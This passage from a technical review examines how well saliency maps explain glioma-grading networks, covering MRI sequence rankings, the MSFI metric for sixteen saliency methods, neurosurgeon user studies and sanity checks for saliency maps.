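A rough calculation nevertheless suggests that the T1c network made poor use of enhancement. If one glioblastoma in 20 is molecular, then by Patel and colleagues' figures about 95% of the 752 HGG patients would have an enhancing tumour. Suppose that 30% to 50% of the 442 LGG patients did too. Labelling every enhancing tumour HGG and every other tumour LGG would then be right for 78% to 86% of patients. The T1c network reached only 79%, although it had the whole image and not just whether the tumour enhanced. It had no T1 scan for comparison and only about 950 training patients, so it may not have learned to recognise enhancement reliably. The estimate is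 too uncertain to prove that the network used enhancement poorly, especially as 115 patients had no T1c scan and the paper does not explain how the network handled them.

Differences between the cohorts could also have produced the near-tie. A program that identified only a scan's cohort could grade 74% of these patients correctly, and the single-sequence networks did only four or five percentage points better. If T1c and FLAIR both contain traces of the scanner or the image processing, those traces would raise both accuracies and make the two sequences seem more similar in their usefulness for grading than their tumour signs justify. Training the single-sequence networks without REMBRANDT and then testing them on it would have helped to check this, but Andrianos and colleagues report that test only for networks that used both sequences.

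An average over all patients can also hide differences between them. In van der Voort and colleagues' two saliency maps, the highest values were on FLAIR for the LGG patient and on T1c for the HGG patient. Some of the network's filters also seemed to respond to contrast enhancement and others to brightness on FLAIR. A radiologist might find it reasonable for a network to rely on T1c for most HGG patients and on FLAIR for most LGG patients, but such a network could have nearly equal average Shapley values for the two sequences.

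The near-tie is therefore not a good reason to reject the network or to conclude that radiologists overvalue T1c. The comparison is between one doctor's reading time and the accuracy of separately trained networks, and neither measure shows how the network with both sequences graded a patient. The T1c network's low accuracy is a better reason for concern, because it can be compared with the accuracy that enhancement alone should achieve.

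### A 2018 comparison with clinical knowledge

The group behind the 2018 grading network had already compared learned sequence importance with clinical knowledge, using a simpler system that outlines lesions. Pereira, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing interpretability of automatically extracted machine learning features*, combined a restricted Boltzmann machine with a random forest. A restricted Boltzmann machine learns recurring patterns in images without any labels. In its usual form, each learned feature *j* switches on with the probability

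$$P(h_j=1\mid x)=\sigma\Big(c_j+\sum_s\sum_q w_{j,s}(q)\,x_s(q)\Big)$$

where *s* runs over the sequences and *q* over the voxels of a small patch. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the weights *w* and the constant *c* come from training. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, then uses the features to classify each voxel.

This design makes sequence importance easier to trace than in a deep network. Each feature has its own weights for each sequence, and no further layers mix the features before the forest uses them. A developer can find the forest's most important features and then check which sequences they depend on. Pereira and colleagues proposed a measure of feature importance that uses both the images and the labels. They applied it globally, to check what the system had learned, and locally, to explain its output for individual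 patients and voxels.

They tested the system on brain tumours and on strokes, where the task was to estimate the penumbra, the tissue that treatment may still save. In both, they found that some learned patterns resembled the way an expert extracts information from the images. This agreement is general and is not a numerical match between the system's ranking of the sequences and radiologists' ranking.

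Pereira's doctoral thesis, *Automatic segmentation and classification of brain tumors based on multisequence MRI images* (2019), reports that the same work also uncovered a bias in the database. The system had therefore learned clinically sensible patterns from biased data. A developer who stopped checking after finding the expected patterns could have missed the bias.

Agreement about sequences is also easier in segmentation than in grading, because the segmentation labels come from the same images the network uses. According to Torda and colleagues, experts drawing the BraTS outlines identify enhancing tumour and necrosis mainly on T1c and oedema on FLAIR. A network that reproduces these outlines has to use T1c and FLAIR or close substitutes for them. Grade labels come from tissue and molecular markers, so they are less directly tied to particular sequences.

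### Rankings since 2024

Newer studies rank MRI sequences for several related tasks. *Partial Information Decomposition as a Multi-Contrast 3D MRI Selection Strategy* (2026) ranks them for segmenting brain tumours, and *Segmentation of Brain Metastases in MRI* ranks them for segmenting tumours that have spread to the brain from other organs. *Optimizing MRI sequence selection for glioma classification* (2026) ranks them for classifying WHO grade, among other tasks, and *Predicting isocitrate dehydrogenase status in glioma* (2025) ranks them for predicting IDH status.

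| Study | Task | Method | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrianos and colleagues | Grades 2 and 3 against grade 4 | Shapley values calculated here from separately trained networks | T1c 13.1 points, FLAIR 12.1 points |
| *Optimizing MRI sequence selection for glioma classification* | WHO grade | Accuracy of a separate model for each sequence | FLAIR first, with three specialised sequences close behind |
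| *Predicting isocitrate dehydrogenase status in glioma* | IDH status | AUC for every combination of T1, T2 and FLAIR | Alone: T2, FLAIR, T1. By loss when left out: T2, T1, FLAIR |
| *Partial Information Decomposition as a Multi-Contrast 3D MRI Selection Strategy* | Brain tumour segmentation | Shapley values of one trained network | FLAIR and T1c highest |
| *Segmentation of Brain Metastases in MRI* | Segmentation of metastases | Performance with different combinations | T1c best alone; T1c, FLAIR and T1 best together |

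T1c and FLAIR are the most important sequences in the tumour segmentation study, as the label definitions would suggest. The study also ranked the sequences before training, using partial information decomposition, which estimates how much of the information about a label is unique to one sequence, how much several sequences share, and how much appears only when they are combined. The pair of T1c and FLAIR scored highest for oedema, enhancing tumour and necrosis. The trained network's Shapley values agreed, and the interaction between T1c and FLAIR was larger than for any other pair. The paper distinguishes the ranking made before training from the Shapley values, which describe how one trained network uses the sequences, given a particular way of representing a missing one.

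For metastases, T1c was the best single sequence, but T2 and FLAIR were better for the abnormal tissue around the tumour. Adding T2 to T1c, FLAIR and T1 lowered the average Dice score, making the outlines slightly worse. The paper attributes this to redundant information and noise. Ranking sequences by how well each performs alone cannot show that adding one to the others can worsen the result.

The WHO grade study uses radiomics, which trains a simpler model on predefined measurements of a tumour, such as its shape and texture. FLAIR had the highest accuracy, 57.4%. Three sequences outside the standard four reached 55.4% to 56.6%: arterial spin labelling (ASL), which measures blood flow; diffusion-weighted imaging, which measures the movement of water; and susceptibility-weighted imaging (SWI), which is sensitive to blood products and calcium. FLAIR was also the most sensitive sequence for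 grade 4, although a radiologist would expect T1c to be. ASL was the most sensitive for grade 2 and SWI for grade 3, so the ranking of sequences depended on the grade.

That result is weak evidence against T1c. The FLAIR model also used the patient's age, which no sequence measures, and the tumour's shape, which other sequences can also show. Even without those extra inputs, differences of one or two points between models with accuracies near 57% would mean little. T1c was not the best single sequence for grading, but the most promising combination across all the tasks was T1c, ASL, SWI and FLAIR.

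The IDH study gives the AUC for every combination of its three sequences, so it is possible to compare three measures on the same data. With an AUC of 0.5 for guessing, the Shapley values are:

| Sequence | AUC alone | Loss in AUC when left out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | 0.667 | 0.125 | 0.177 |
| FLAIR | 0.625 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| T1 | 0.583 | 0.084 | 0.115 |

T2 ranks first by every measure. T1 performs worst on its own, but leaving it out lowers performance more than leaving out FLAIR does. This would be expected if FLAIR mostly repeats information in T2 while T1 adds something different. Adding T1 to T2 raised the AUC from 0.667 to 0.854, and adding FLAIR as well raised it only to 0.917. The paper describes T1 and T2 as crucial, which fits the drops in performance when each sequence is left out but not the Shapley values, where FLAIR is slightly ahead of T1.

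There are probably too few data to tell whether the network relies more on T1 or FLAIR. The standard deviation of the AUC was as high as 0.164 for some combinations. All seven AUC values are multiples of 1/48 after rounding, which suggests a very small test set, such as six patients with one IDH status and eight with the other (48 pairs). If so, the difference in AUC between removing T1 and removing FLAIR is equivalent to the ranking of a single pair of patients.

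## How did sixteen saliency methods fare in tests with neurosurgeons?

Most saliency methods can produce a separate map for each MRI sequence, but these maps are useful only if they reflect how the network used each sequence. *One Map Does Not Fit All* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2021) tested this for sixteen methods, with one neurosurgeon judging the maps. In 2022, Jin and colleagues published a fuller evaluation with six neurosurgeons, which also checked whether implausible maps tend to accompany wrong grades. The group then ran a larger study of whether maps help surgeons grade gliomas.

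### The five networks

The evaluation used BraTS 2020, which has 293 patients with HGG and 76 with LGG. Jin and colleagues trained a 3D network with six convolutional layers by five-fold cross-validation, which produced five trained networks, each tested on different patients. Mean accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 79.4% for always predicting HGG.

Shapley values served as the reference for how much each network relied on each sequence, and the 2021 paper lists them. Subtracting their sum from a network's accuracy gives its accuracy with all four sequences blank, shown in the last column:

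| Network | T1 | T1c | T2 | FLAIR | Accuracy | Accuracy with blank input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.55 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 90.5% | 21% |
| 2 | −0.04 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 90.5% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.012 | −0.007 | −0.005 | 82.4% | 80% |
| 4 | −0.07 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 85.1% | 22% |
| 5 | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 90.4% | 20% |

T1c ranks first and FLAIR second in four of the five networks, which agrees with the neurosurgeon who spent most of the reading time on T1c. T1c's lead is much larger here than in the separately trained networks of Andrianos and colleagues, who found a near-tie.

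Jin and colleagues suspected that poor training caused the small values of network 3. The last column shows another possible cause. Network 3 predicts HGG for a blank scan, while the other four networks predict LGG. Its accuracy is therefore already 80% without any sequences, which leaves almost no gain to divide among them. Network 3 was also weak, grading only two more of its 74 test patients correctly than it would have by always predicting HGG.

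### Does the map rank the sequences correctly?

To measure agreement on sequence importance, Jin and colleagues compare the order of a map's totals on the four sequences with the order of the four Shapley values, using Kendall's rank correlation. Four sequences form six pairs, so without ties the correlation is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{6}$$

where *C* is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings and *D* the number in opposite order. For network 1, the Shapley order is T1c, FLAIR, T1, T2. A map with the order T1c, FLAIR, T2, T1 has five pairs right and one wrong, so τ = 4/6 = 0.67. Random orders would average 0.

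This measure compares each patient's map with a single ranking for all the test patients. If a network relied on T1c for HGG and on FLAIR for LGG, an accurate map for an LGG patient would score badly. A method that always ranked T1c first would score well, even if its maps did not reflect how the network used each scan.

### How MSFI works

The second measure, modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), also takes account of where the high values lie. For each sequence *m*, the program calculates the share of the map's total that falls inside the tumour mask. MSFI is the average of these shares, weighted by sequence importance φ:

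$$\text{MSFI}=\frac{\sum_m \varphi_m\,r_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m},\qquad r_m=\frac{\text{map total inside the mask on sequence } m}{\text{map total on sequence } m}$$

For real scans, the weights are Shapley values computed by blanking only the tumour region, then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In network 1 they are 1.00 for T1c, 0.79 for FLAIR, 0.12 for T1 and 0 for T2.

Here is a calculation with T1c and FLAIR only. Suppose a map has a total of 100 on T1c, 60 of it inside the tumour, and a total of 50 on FLAIR, 10 of it inside. The shares are 0.60 and 0.20, and

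$$\text{MSFI}=\frac{1.00\times0.60+0.79\times0.20}{1.00+0.79}=\frac{0.758}{1.79}\approx0.42$$

If the shares were swapped, with 0.20 on T1c and 0.60 on FLAIR, MSFI would be 0.38. The change is small because the two weights are similar.

The FLAIR total could be 5,000 instead of 50 without changing the result, as long as a fifth of it was inside the tumour. MSFI therefore tests whether a map falls on the tumour in the important sequences. Jin and colleagues also designed it to test whether the map favours those sequences, but it does not. MSFI had a correlation of 0.96 with the unweighted share of the map inside the tumour, so the weighting made little difference in practice.

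On real scans, MSFI measures plausibility because the mask shows where an expert would look. To measure faithfulness with it, Jin and colleagues needed to know in advance what evidence the network used.

### A network with known evidence

They created this network with artificial tumours. An image generator drew round tumours to represent LGG and irregular ones to represent HGG, on two-dimensional brain slices with four sequences. On T1c the tumour's shape always matched the label. On FLAIR it matched with a probability of 70%, and T1 and T2 contained no information about the class. The researchers trained a 2D network on these slices and then tested it on two sets of images in which T1c and FLAIR contradicted each other:

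| Test images | Shape on T1c | Shape on FLAIR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | Always matches the label | Matches in 70% | 0.96 |
| T1c set, tumours only | Always matches | Never matches | 0.99 |
| FLAIR set, tumours only | Never matches | Always matches | 0 |

Whenever the sequences disagreed, the network's prediction agreed with T1c. Jin and colleagues therefore set the importance of T1c to 1 and that of the other sequences to 0, which made MSFI the share of the T1c saliency map inside the tumour.

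The test shows that T1c decides the output when the two sequences conflict. FLAIR could still have a small influence, but this matters little because the FLAIR map no longer counts towards the score. A more serious problem is that round and irregular tumours differ in their outline, so a faithful map might highlight both sides of it. The researchers also smoothed the maps, which spreads values across the edge. Even an excellent method could therefore score well below 1.

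### Results for the sixteen methods

The table orders the methods by their score on the synthetic images. The "right or wrong" column shows whether MSFI on the real scans differed between patients the network graded correctly and incorrectly.

| Method | Rank correlation | Synthetic MSFI | BraTS MSFI | Right or wrong | Surgeons' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.48 | Not significant | 0.6 |
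| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.50 | *p* < 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Input × gradient | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.51 | *p* < 0.05 | 0.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.54 | *p* < 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.48 | *p* < 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.28 | *p* < 0.001 | 0.6 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.48 | *p* < 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Feature ablation | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.48 | *p* < 0.001 | 0.4 |
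| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.34 | Not significant | 0.6 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.38 | *p* < 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | – | 0.08 | 0.28 | *p* < 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Feature permutation | – | 0.08 | 0.23 | Not significant | 0.1 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.24 | *p* < 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Deconvolution | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.26 | Not significant | 0.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.27 | *p* < 0.05 | 0.7 |
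| Grad-CAM | – | 0.02 | 0.04 | *p* < 0.001 | 0.0 |

Most methods ranked the sequences fairly well. Of the thirteen that give separate maps, all but feature ablation had a mean correlation of at least 0.47, so on average they put about three quarters of the pairs or more in the right order. Scores varied widely between patients for most methods, but SmoothGrad scored exactly 0.67 on every scan.

The synthetic results were much worse, and no method reached 0.5. Guided backpropagation came closest, but it tends to highlight edges in any image, and the evidence in this test was an edge. Its score may therefore overstate how faithful it would be for a network that uses texture or enhancement.

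A flat map would get a score equal to the tumour's share of the image. In the *SVD-Fusion CAM* test, gliomas covered about 4% of the slice on average. If the artificial tumours were of similar size, the maps from LIME, deconvolution, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM were hardly more concentrated on the tumour than a flat map.

### Can an implausible map warn of a wrong grade?

For twelve of the sixteen methods, MSFI on the real scans differed significantly between the scans the network graded correctly and those it graded incorrectly. But when Jin and colleagues plotted the scores, the two groups overlapped so much that a doctor deciding whether to trust the network would probably not notice the difference.

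A real difference between the scores of maps for right and wrong grades can still be of little use, as an invented example shows. The five networks together misgraded 45 of the 369 patients. Suppose a doctor questions every grade whose map scores below some limit, and that 60% of the maps for wrong grades and 40% of those for right grades fall below it. The doctor would question 27 wrong grades and 130 right ones, and would leave 18 wrong grades unquestioned. Only 17% of the questioned grades would be wrong, compared with 12% of all grades.

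Some of the difference may also have come from the networks rather than the individual patients. Network 3 made 13 of the 45 errors, and most of its maps scored very low, including those for patients it graded correctly. Pooling the networks would therefore link low scores with errors even if network 3's maps scored equally low for its errors and its correct grades. Tumour size could have a similar effect, because a large tumour contains more of any diffuse map.

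Grad-CAM is the clearest example of a result that is statistically significant but not useful. It has one of the smallest *p*-values in the table, but its mean MSFI is 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.03, a scale on which no surgeon could see a difference.

### Why did Grad-CAM do so badly here?

In this evaluation, the mean IoU between Grad-CAM maps and tumour masks was 0.02. Andrianos and colleagues reported 0.56 in 2026, and *BrainFusionNet* reached 0.70 on two-dimensional slices. All three used Grad-CAM, so the difference must come from the networks, the scans or the calculation.

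All sixteen methods had an IoU of 0.08 or less in the 2022 evaluation, including some whose maps were concentrated on the tumour. The threshold for counting a voxel as part of the highlighted region probably explains much of this. Guided backpropagation had an IoU of 0.02, even though it placed 34% of its total saliency inside the tumour. A 100 ml tumour fills only about 1% of the 8.9-litre image. Jin and colleagues do not give the threshold they used. If they counted every voxel with a positive value, the region could easily have covered several litres. A 5-litre region that contained an entire 100 ml tumour would have an IoU of 0.02.

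The threshold cannot be the only cause, because the share of the map inside the tumour does not depend on a threshold. For Grad-CAM this share was 2%, about the same as for a uniform map of the whole image and less than the 7% for a uniform map of the brain alone. The Grad-CAM maps missed the tumour, while other methods applied to the same networks found it.

The network's structure is a likely reason. Andrianos and colleagues' network ends in an average and one linear layer, so Grad-CAM's averaging probably lost little information at the layer they used. Jin and colleagues' network is modelled on VGG, a type of network that ends in fully connected layers, which can give each location its own weight. Grad-CAM replaces these weights with their average, so a feature that counts for HGG in one place and against it in another can get almost no weight.

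The choice of layer also affects how coarse a saliency map is. Jin and colleagues do not name the layer they used, but a late layer in a six-layer network could be even coarser than the last layer that Andrianos and colleagues avoided.

Finally, the 2026 network had learned more. It had 1,194 patients to learn from, and its accuracy was 25 percentage points above that of always answering HGG, compared with 8 points for the 2022 networks. But the 2022 networks did use the tumour. According to the Shapley values for the tumour region, blanking the tumour on all four sequences lowered the accuracy of network 1 from 91% to about 53%. Although a blanked region is an unnatural input, such a large fall is hard to reconcile with Grad-CAM maps that show almost nothing in the tumour.

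### Six surgeons and two scans

The six neurosurgeons rated how closely each map matched their clinical judgement. They saw maps from all sixteen methods for two scans, one that the network had graded correctly and one that it had misgraded. One surgeon gave a feature ablation map 75 out of 100 because it showed the tumour well on FLAIR but did not prioritise T1c.

The surgeons barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement observed between raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

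$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.16, and a second statistic, Fleiss' kappa, was slightly below zero. With so little agreement and only two scans, the average ratings are a rough guide at best, and a different group of surgeons might have preferred other methods.

SmoothGrad had the highest rating, 0.7, but nearly the lowest synthetic MSFI, 0.03. Guided Grad-CAM had a rating of 0.1 and the second-highest synthetic MSFI. Across all sixteen methods, the correlation between rating and synthetic MSFI is only about 0.27. The comparison is indirect because the surgeons rated maps of a 3D glioma network, while the synthetic MSFI comes from a 2D network. Still, it gives no reason to think that surgeons can identify the faithful methods by looking at the maps.

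This matters because the surgeons tended to assume that the maps were faithful. Jin and colleagues observed that the surgeons accepted or rejected the network's grade depending on how plausible the map seemed.

### Thirty-five surgeons and 25 scans

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues then measured whether a saliency map changes how well surgeons grade gliomas. Jin and Fatehi had released the main results as a preprint in December 2022. The 35 participants were 12 attending neurosurgeons, 2 fellows and 21 residents in Canada. The researchers also invited radiologists, but none took part.

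Each surgeon graded 25 BraTS scans, 18 of glioblastoma and 7 labelled grade 2 or 3. The surgeon first graded each scan unaided, then could revise that answer after seeing the network's grade, and again after seeing a saliency map. The network graded 22 of the 25 scans correctly (88%).

Jin and colleagues chose SmoothGrad for the maps because it scored 0.33, the highest of the sixteen methods, in a feature-removal test on this network. The test removes parts of the scan in the map's order of importance and records how quickly accuracy falls. The score is the area under the accuracy curve for removal in random order minus the area for removal in the map's order.

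The choice of test determined which maps the surgeons saw. In the earlier evaluation, LIME scored highest on a similar removal test, at 0.37, but its MSFI on the synthetic test was only 0.05. Across the sixteen methods, scores on the two tests were almost uncorrelated (about −0.05). The group had good reason to prefer a test on the glioma network itself, but the synthetic test would have led it to choose guided backpropagation.

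The surgeons' mean accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% when they saw the network's grade, and 88.5% when they also saw the saliency map. The first gain was significant (*p* = 0.002), but the second was not (*p* = 0.35). Neither form of help made the surgeons significantly more accurate than the network alone.

The decision counts show where the gains came from:

| | Unaided | With the grade | With the grade and map |
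|---|---|---|---|
| All readings correct (of 759) | 626 (82.5%) | 654 (86.2%) | 659 (86.8%) |
| Network right (of 670) | 576 (86.0%) | 612 (91.3%) | 616 (91.9%) |
| Network wrong (of 89) | 50 (56.2%) | 42 (47.2%) | 43 (48.3%) |

The percentages in the first row differ from the means above because six surgeons stopped early and the means weight every surgeon equally, even those who read only two or three of the 25 scans.

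Seeing the network's grade led surgeons to change 44 answers, always towards that grade, which corrected 36 and made 8 wrong. After seeing the map, they changed only 13 more, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse. Even if the map caused all 13 changes, the net gain was 5 readings in 759.

### Did the map help surgeons catch the network's errors?

For safety, the last row of the table is the most important. When the network was wrong, its grade persuaded surgeons to abandon eight correct answers, and the map brought back a net total of one. Five scans show what happened in more detail:

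| Scan | Network's grade | Surgeons correct unaided | With the grade | With the map | Map rating (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma, no. 171 | LGG (wrong) | 83% | 70% | 77% | 5.1 |
| Glioblastoma, no. 212 | LGG (wrong) | 83% | 70% | 67% | 4.1 |
| Labelled grade 2 or 3, no. 270 | HGG (wrong by the label) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.7 |
| Glioblastoma, no. 099 | HGG (right) | 19% | 35% | 42% | 3.9 |
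| Grade 2 or 3, no. 325 | LGG (right) | 87% | 93% | 93% | 3.1 |

The map helped slightly with one missed glioblastoma (a difference of two answers among 30 surgeons) and did slight harm with the other (a difference of one answer among 30).

All 29 surgeons who read scan 270 graded it as glioblastoma, as did the network, although it was labelled lower-grade. The tumour had an irregular shape, an enhancing rim and what looked like a necrotic centre, and the map highlighted the rim. Jin and colleagues could not determine whether this was a lower-grade tumour with misleading signs, a labelling mistake or a biopsy that had missed the worst part of the tumour. If the label is correct, the network's grade was wrong but its map looked plausible, so the surgeons had no reason to object. If the label is wrong, the network made only two errors, which leaves even less evidence on whether maps help to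 catch errors. The main results were the same with either label.

The network correctly graded the two scans with the lowest-rated maps. A surgeon who distrusted every map with an average rating below 5 would have questioned the network's grades for scans 325, 099 and 212, two of which were correct.

The maps for the missed glioblastomas may have been rated low partly because the network graded these tumours as LGG, and not only because that grade was wrong. Averaging the published ratings gives 6.6 for maps of the 16 correct HGG outputs, 5.2 for the 6 correct LGG outputs and 4.6 for the two missed glioblastomas. These averages support the suspicion, raised by the scattered map in the 2018 study, that maps for LGG outputs look less convincing even when the grade is right.

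### What the surgeons said about the maps

Two thirds of the surgeons asked to see the saliency map for fewer than 30% of the scans, though the survey showed it to them every time, whether or not they asked. Five never asked and three always did. Surgeons were more likely to ask when they disagreed with the network.

In interviews, five surgeons described using the map to check the network's reasoning. When the map matched the features they considered important, they trusted the grade more. One said they would not trust even a correct grade if the map marked the ventricles as more important than the tumour. This check works only if the map is faithful and if the network's reliance on the tumour makes its grade more likely to be right.

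They also complained that the map showed a location without the reason it was highlighted. One could not tell whether an area was highlighted because of necrosis, since a larger area of necrosis elsewhere was not. Several did find that the maps helped them notice small second lesions they had missed. That can improve a reading even if the map poorly explains how the network reached its grade.

### How strong is the negative result?

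The study gives good evidence that a SmoothGrad map adds little once a surgeon has seen the network's grade, but it cannot rule out a small benefit. The group estimated from a pilot that 13 participants would be enough, but that estimate was for the large effect of the grade itself. The *p*-value of 0.35 includes a correction for three comparisons and would be about 0.12 without it.

The order of the steps also makes the effect of the map hard to isolate. Surgeons saw it only after answering twice, so they may have been reluctant to change their minds again. But some of the 13 changes might have happened without a map, because the surgeons were looking at the scan a third time. A control group that took a third look without a map would have separated these effects.

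The result is specific to one saliency method and a network about as accurate as the surgeons. The network made only three errors on the 25 scans, so the result is weak evidence about how often saliency maps expose errors in general.

### Results from other user studies

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for image classification and related tasks, based on a search in February 2024. Of these, 47 compared people who had maps with people who did not. Some reported several outcomes, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

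| Effect of the maps on performance | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|
| Benefit | 26 (55.3%) |
| No effect | 33 (70.2%) |
| Harm | 14 (29.8%) |

These figures count any result in any condition, regardless of its size. Most participants were laypeople looking at everyday photographs, and only six of the 68 studies used medical images.

Müller found that saliency maps usually did not help experts classify medical images. This conclusion rests on three studies, including the one of 35 neurosurgeons, so it is only partly independent support. In another, on diabetic eye disease, maps helped when the network was right but led some experts to diagnose disease in normal images. In other tasks, maps often made people more likely to agree with a network without making them more accurate.

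Maps helped most consistently when people had to find a bias in the network. In several experiments, participants with maps were more likely to notice that a network relied on an artefact in the images, and AI developers described using maps to find such faults. This fits the experience of Pereira and colleagues, whose maps drew attention to the brain border but were much less convincing as a check on a single patient's grade. Müller also reports failures to find bias. In one experiment, some participants could not tell from the maps whether a network was using the object in a picture or the caption printed on it.

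## Can a map mislead about what the network uses?

The surgeons in Jin and colleagues' studies tended to trust a grade when the saliency map fell on features they considered important. But a map can fall on the tumour simply because the tumour stands out in the image, whatever the network has learned. The opposite error occurs when a map highlights healthy tissue that the network uses, even though that tissue contains no information about the grade.

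### Scrambling the weights

A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change if the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working down to the first, and recomputed the maps for the same images. They used a large network for photographs and smaller ones for images of handwritten digits and clothing.

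| Method | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes |
| Input × gradient, integrated gradients | Looks similar, but the ranking of positive and negative values collapses |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change |

Guided backpropagation, one of the two methods Pereira and colleagues used, produced nearly the same saliency map for a trained network as for one with random weights.

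Input × gradient and integrated gradients maps keep their appearance when the network's weights are randomised because both methods multiply by the voxel's brightness. If the gradients were random but similar in size everywhere, a rim voxel with a brightness of 3 would score about six times as high as a voxel with a brightness of 0.5. The random weights do change which values are positive and which are negative, but a figure that shows only absolute values hides this.

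Even Grad-CAM's result depends on how one measures change. Its maps of photographs stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did when compared by structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images look.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised the random labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The equivalent for gliomas would be a network trained on randomly assigned grades whose maps still highlighted the tumour.

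Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. Grad-CAM passed, yet its maps missed the tumour almost completely in Jin and colleagues' glioma networks.

### Why edges light up

A network with a single convolutional layer shows how random weights can produce a map of edges. Suppose the network applies one filter everywhere, sets negative outputs to zero and adds up the rest. The slope of its score *y* at position *p* is

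$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x(p)}=\sum_q a(p-q)\,w(q)$$

where *w* contains the filter's weights, and *a* is 1 where the filter's output is positive and 0 where it is negative. In a region of uniform brightness, *a* is the same everywhere, so the slope is constant. Near an edge, *a* can switch on or off, and the slope changes.

Here is an invented row of voxels with an edge in the middle, whose values continue unchanged past both ends. The filter's arbitrary weights are 1 for the left neighbour, −2 for the voxel itself and 0.5 for the right neighbour.

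| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Voxel 5 | Voxel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Filter output before the cut at zero | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −5 | −2 | −2 |
| Slope of the score | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The map is zero except beside the edge, even though the network has learned nothing. Different random weights would give different slopes, so the plain gradient passes the test, but the slopes would still vary only near the edge.

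Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that guided backpropagation and deconvolution partly reconstruct the input image, and that under certain conditions they do so even when the network's weights are random. Both methods discard negative signals at every layer, which probably contributes, because a signal's sign helps determine which class a feature supports.

A bright tumour rim is a poor test of whether a saliency map shows what the network uses. On T1c, the enhancing rim of a glioblastoma lies between a dark core and darker surrounding tissue, so it has a sharp edge on each side. A Sobel filter, a standard edge detector that involves no network, would highlight it too. A guided backpropagation map could show the rim whether the network graded the tumour by enhancement or by size, or had not learned to grade tumours.

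The same problem affects the brain border in Pereira and colleagues' maps. Their new standardisation removed the step in brightness at that border from the scans themselves, so the border would have faded from an edge detector's output too.

### Does failing the test condemn a method?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that guided backpropagation had failed sanity checks partly because of the images used. A typical photograph or digit image contains one conspicuous object. A trained network should respond to that object, but a random network may respond to it too, so their saliency maps can look alike even if the method works.

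Researchers designed tasks in which only one of two objects determined the correct label. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they paired two photographs, only one of which determined the label, and the network reached about 77% accuracy. In their example maps, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one.

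Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the network, but they object that the result of the test depends on the task. On their tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass, so they argue that the test gives no reason to prefer either.

A scan with one enhancing tumour is similar to an image containing a single object. If the saliency maps of a trained and an untrained network both highlight the tumour's rim, the saliency method may be insensitive to training, or the rim may be the correct region to highlight. In either case, the highlighted rim is not evidence that the network learned to use that region.

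### Replications on medical data

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one for detecting pneumothorax (air around a lung) and the other for pneumonia. A method passed if randomising the network changed its maps at least as much as the maps of two different patients differed from each other.

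Five of the eight methods failed the test on pneumothorax, and two failed on pneumonia. Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both, which contradicts the 2018 result for guided backpropagation. The pass mark may partly explain this. Chest X-rays look much alike, so two patients' maps may already be similar, which makes the test easier to pass.

The group also measured how well the maps located the disease, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. One baseline was an "average mask", the mean of all the expert outlines in the training and validation data. It is the same for every patient and uses no network.

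| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

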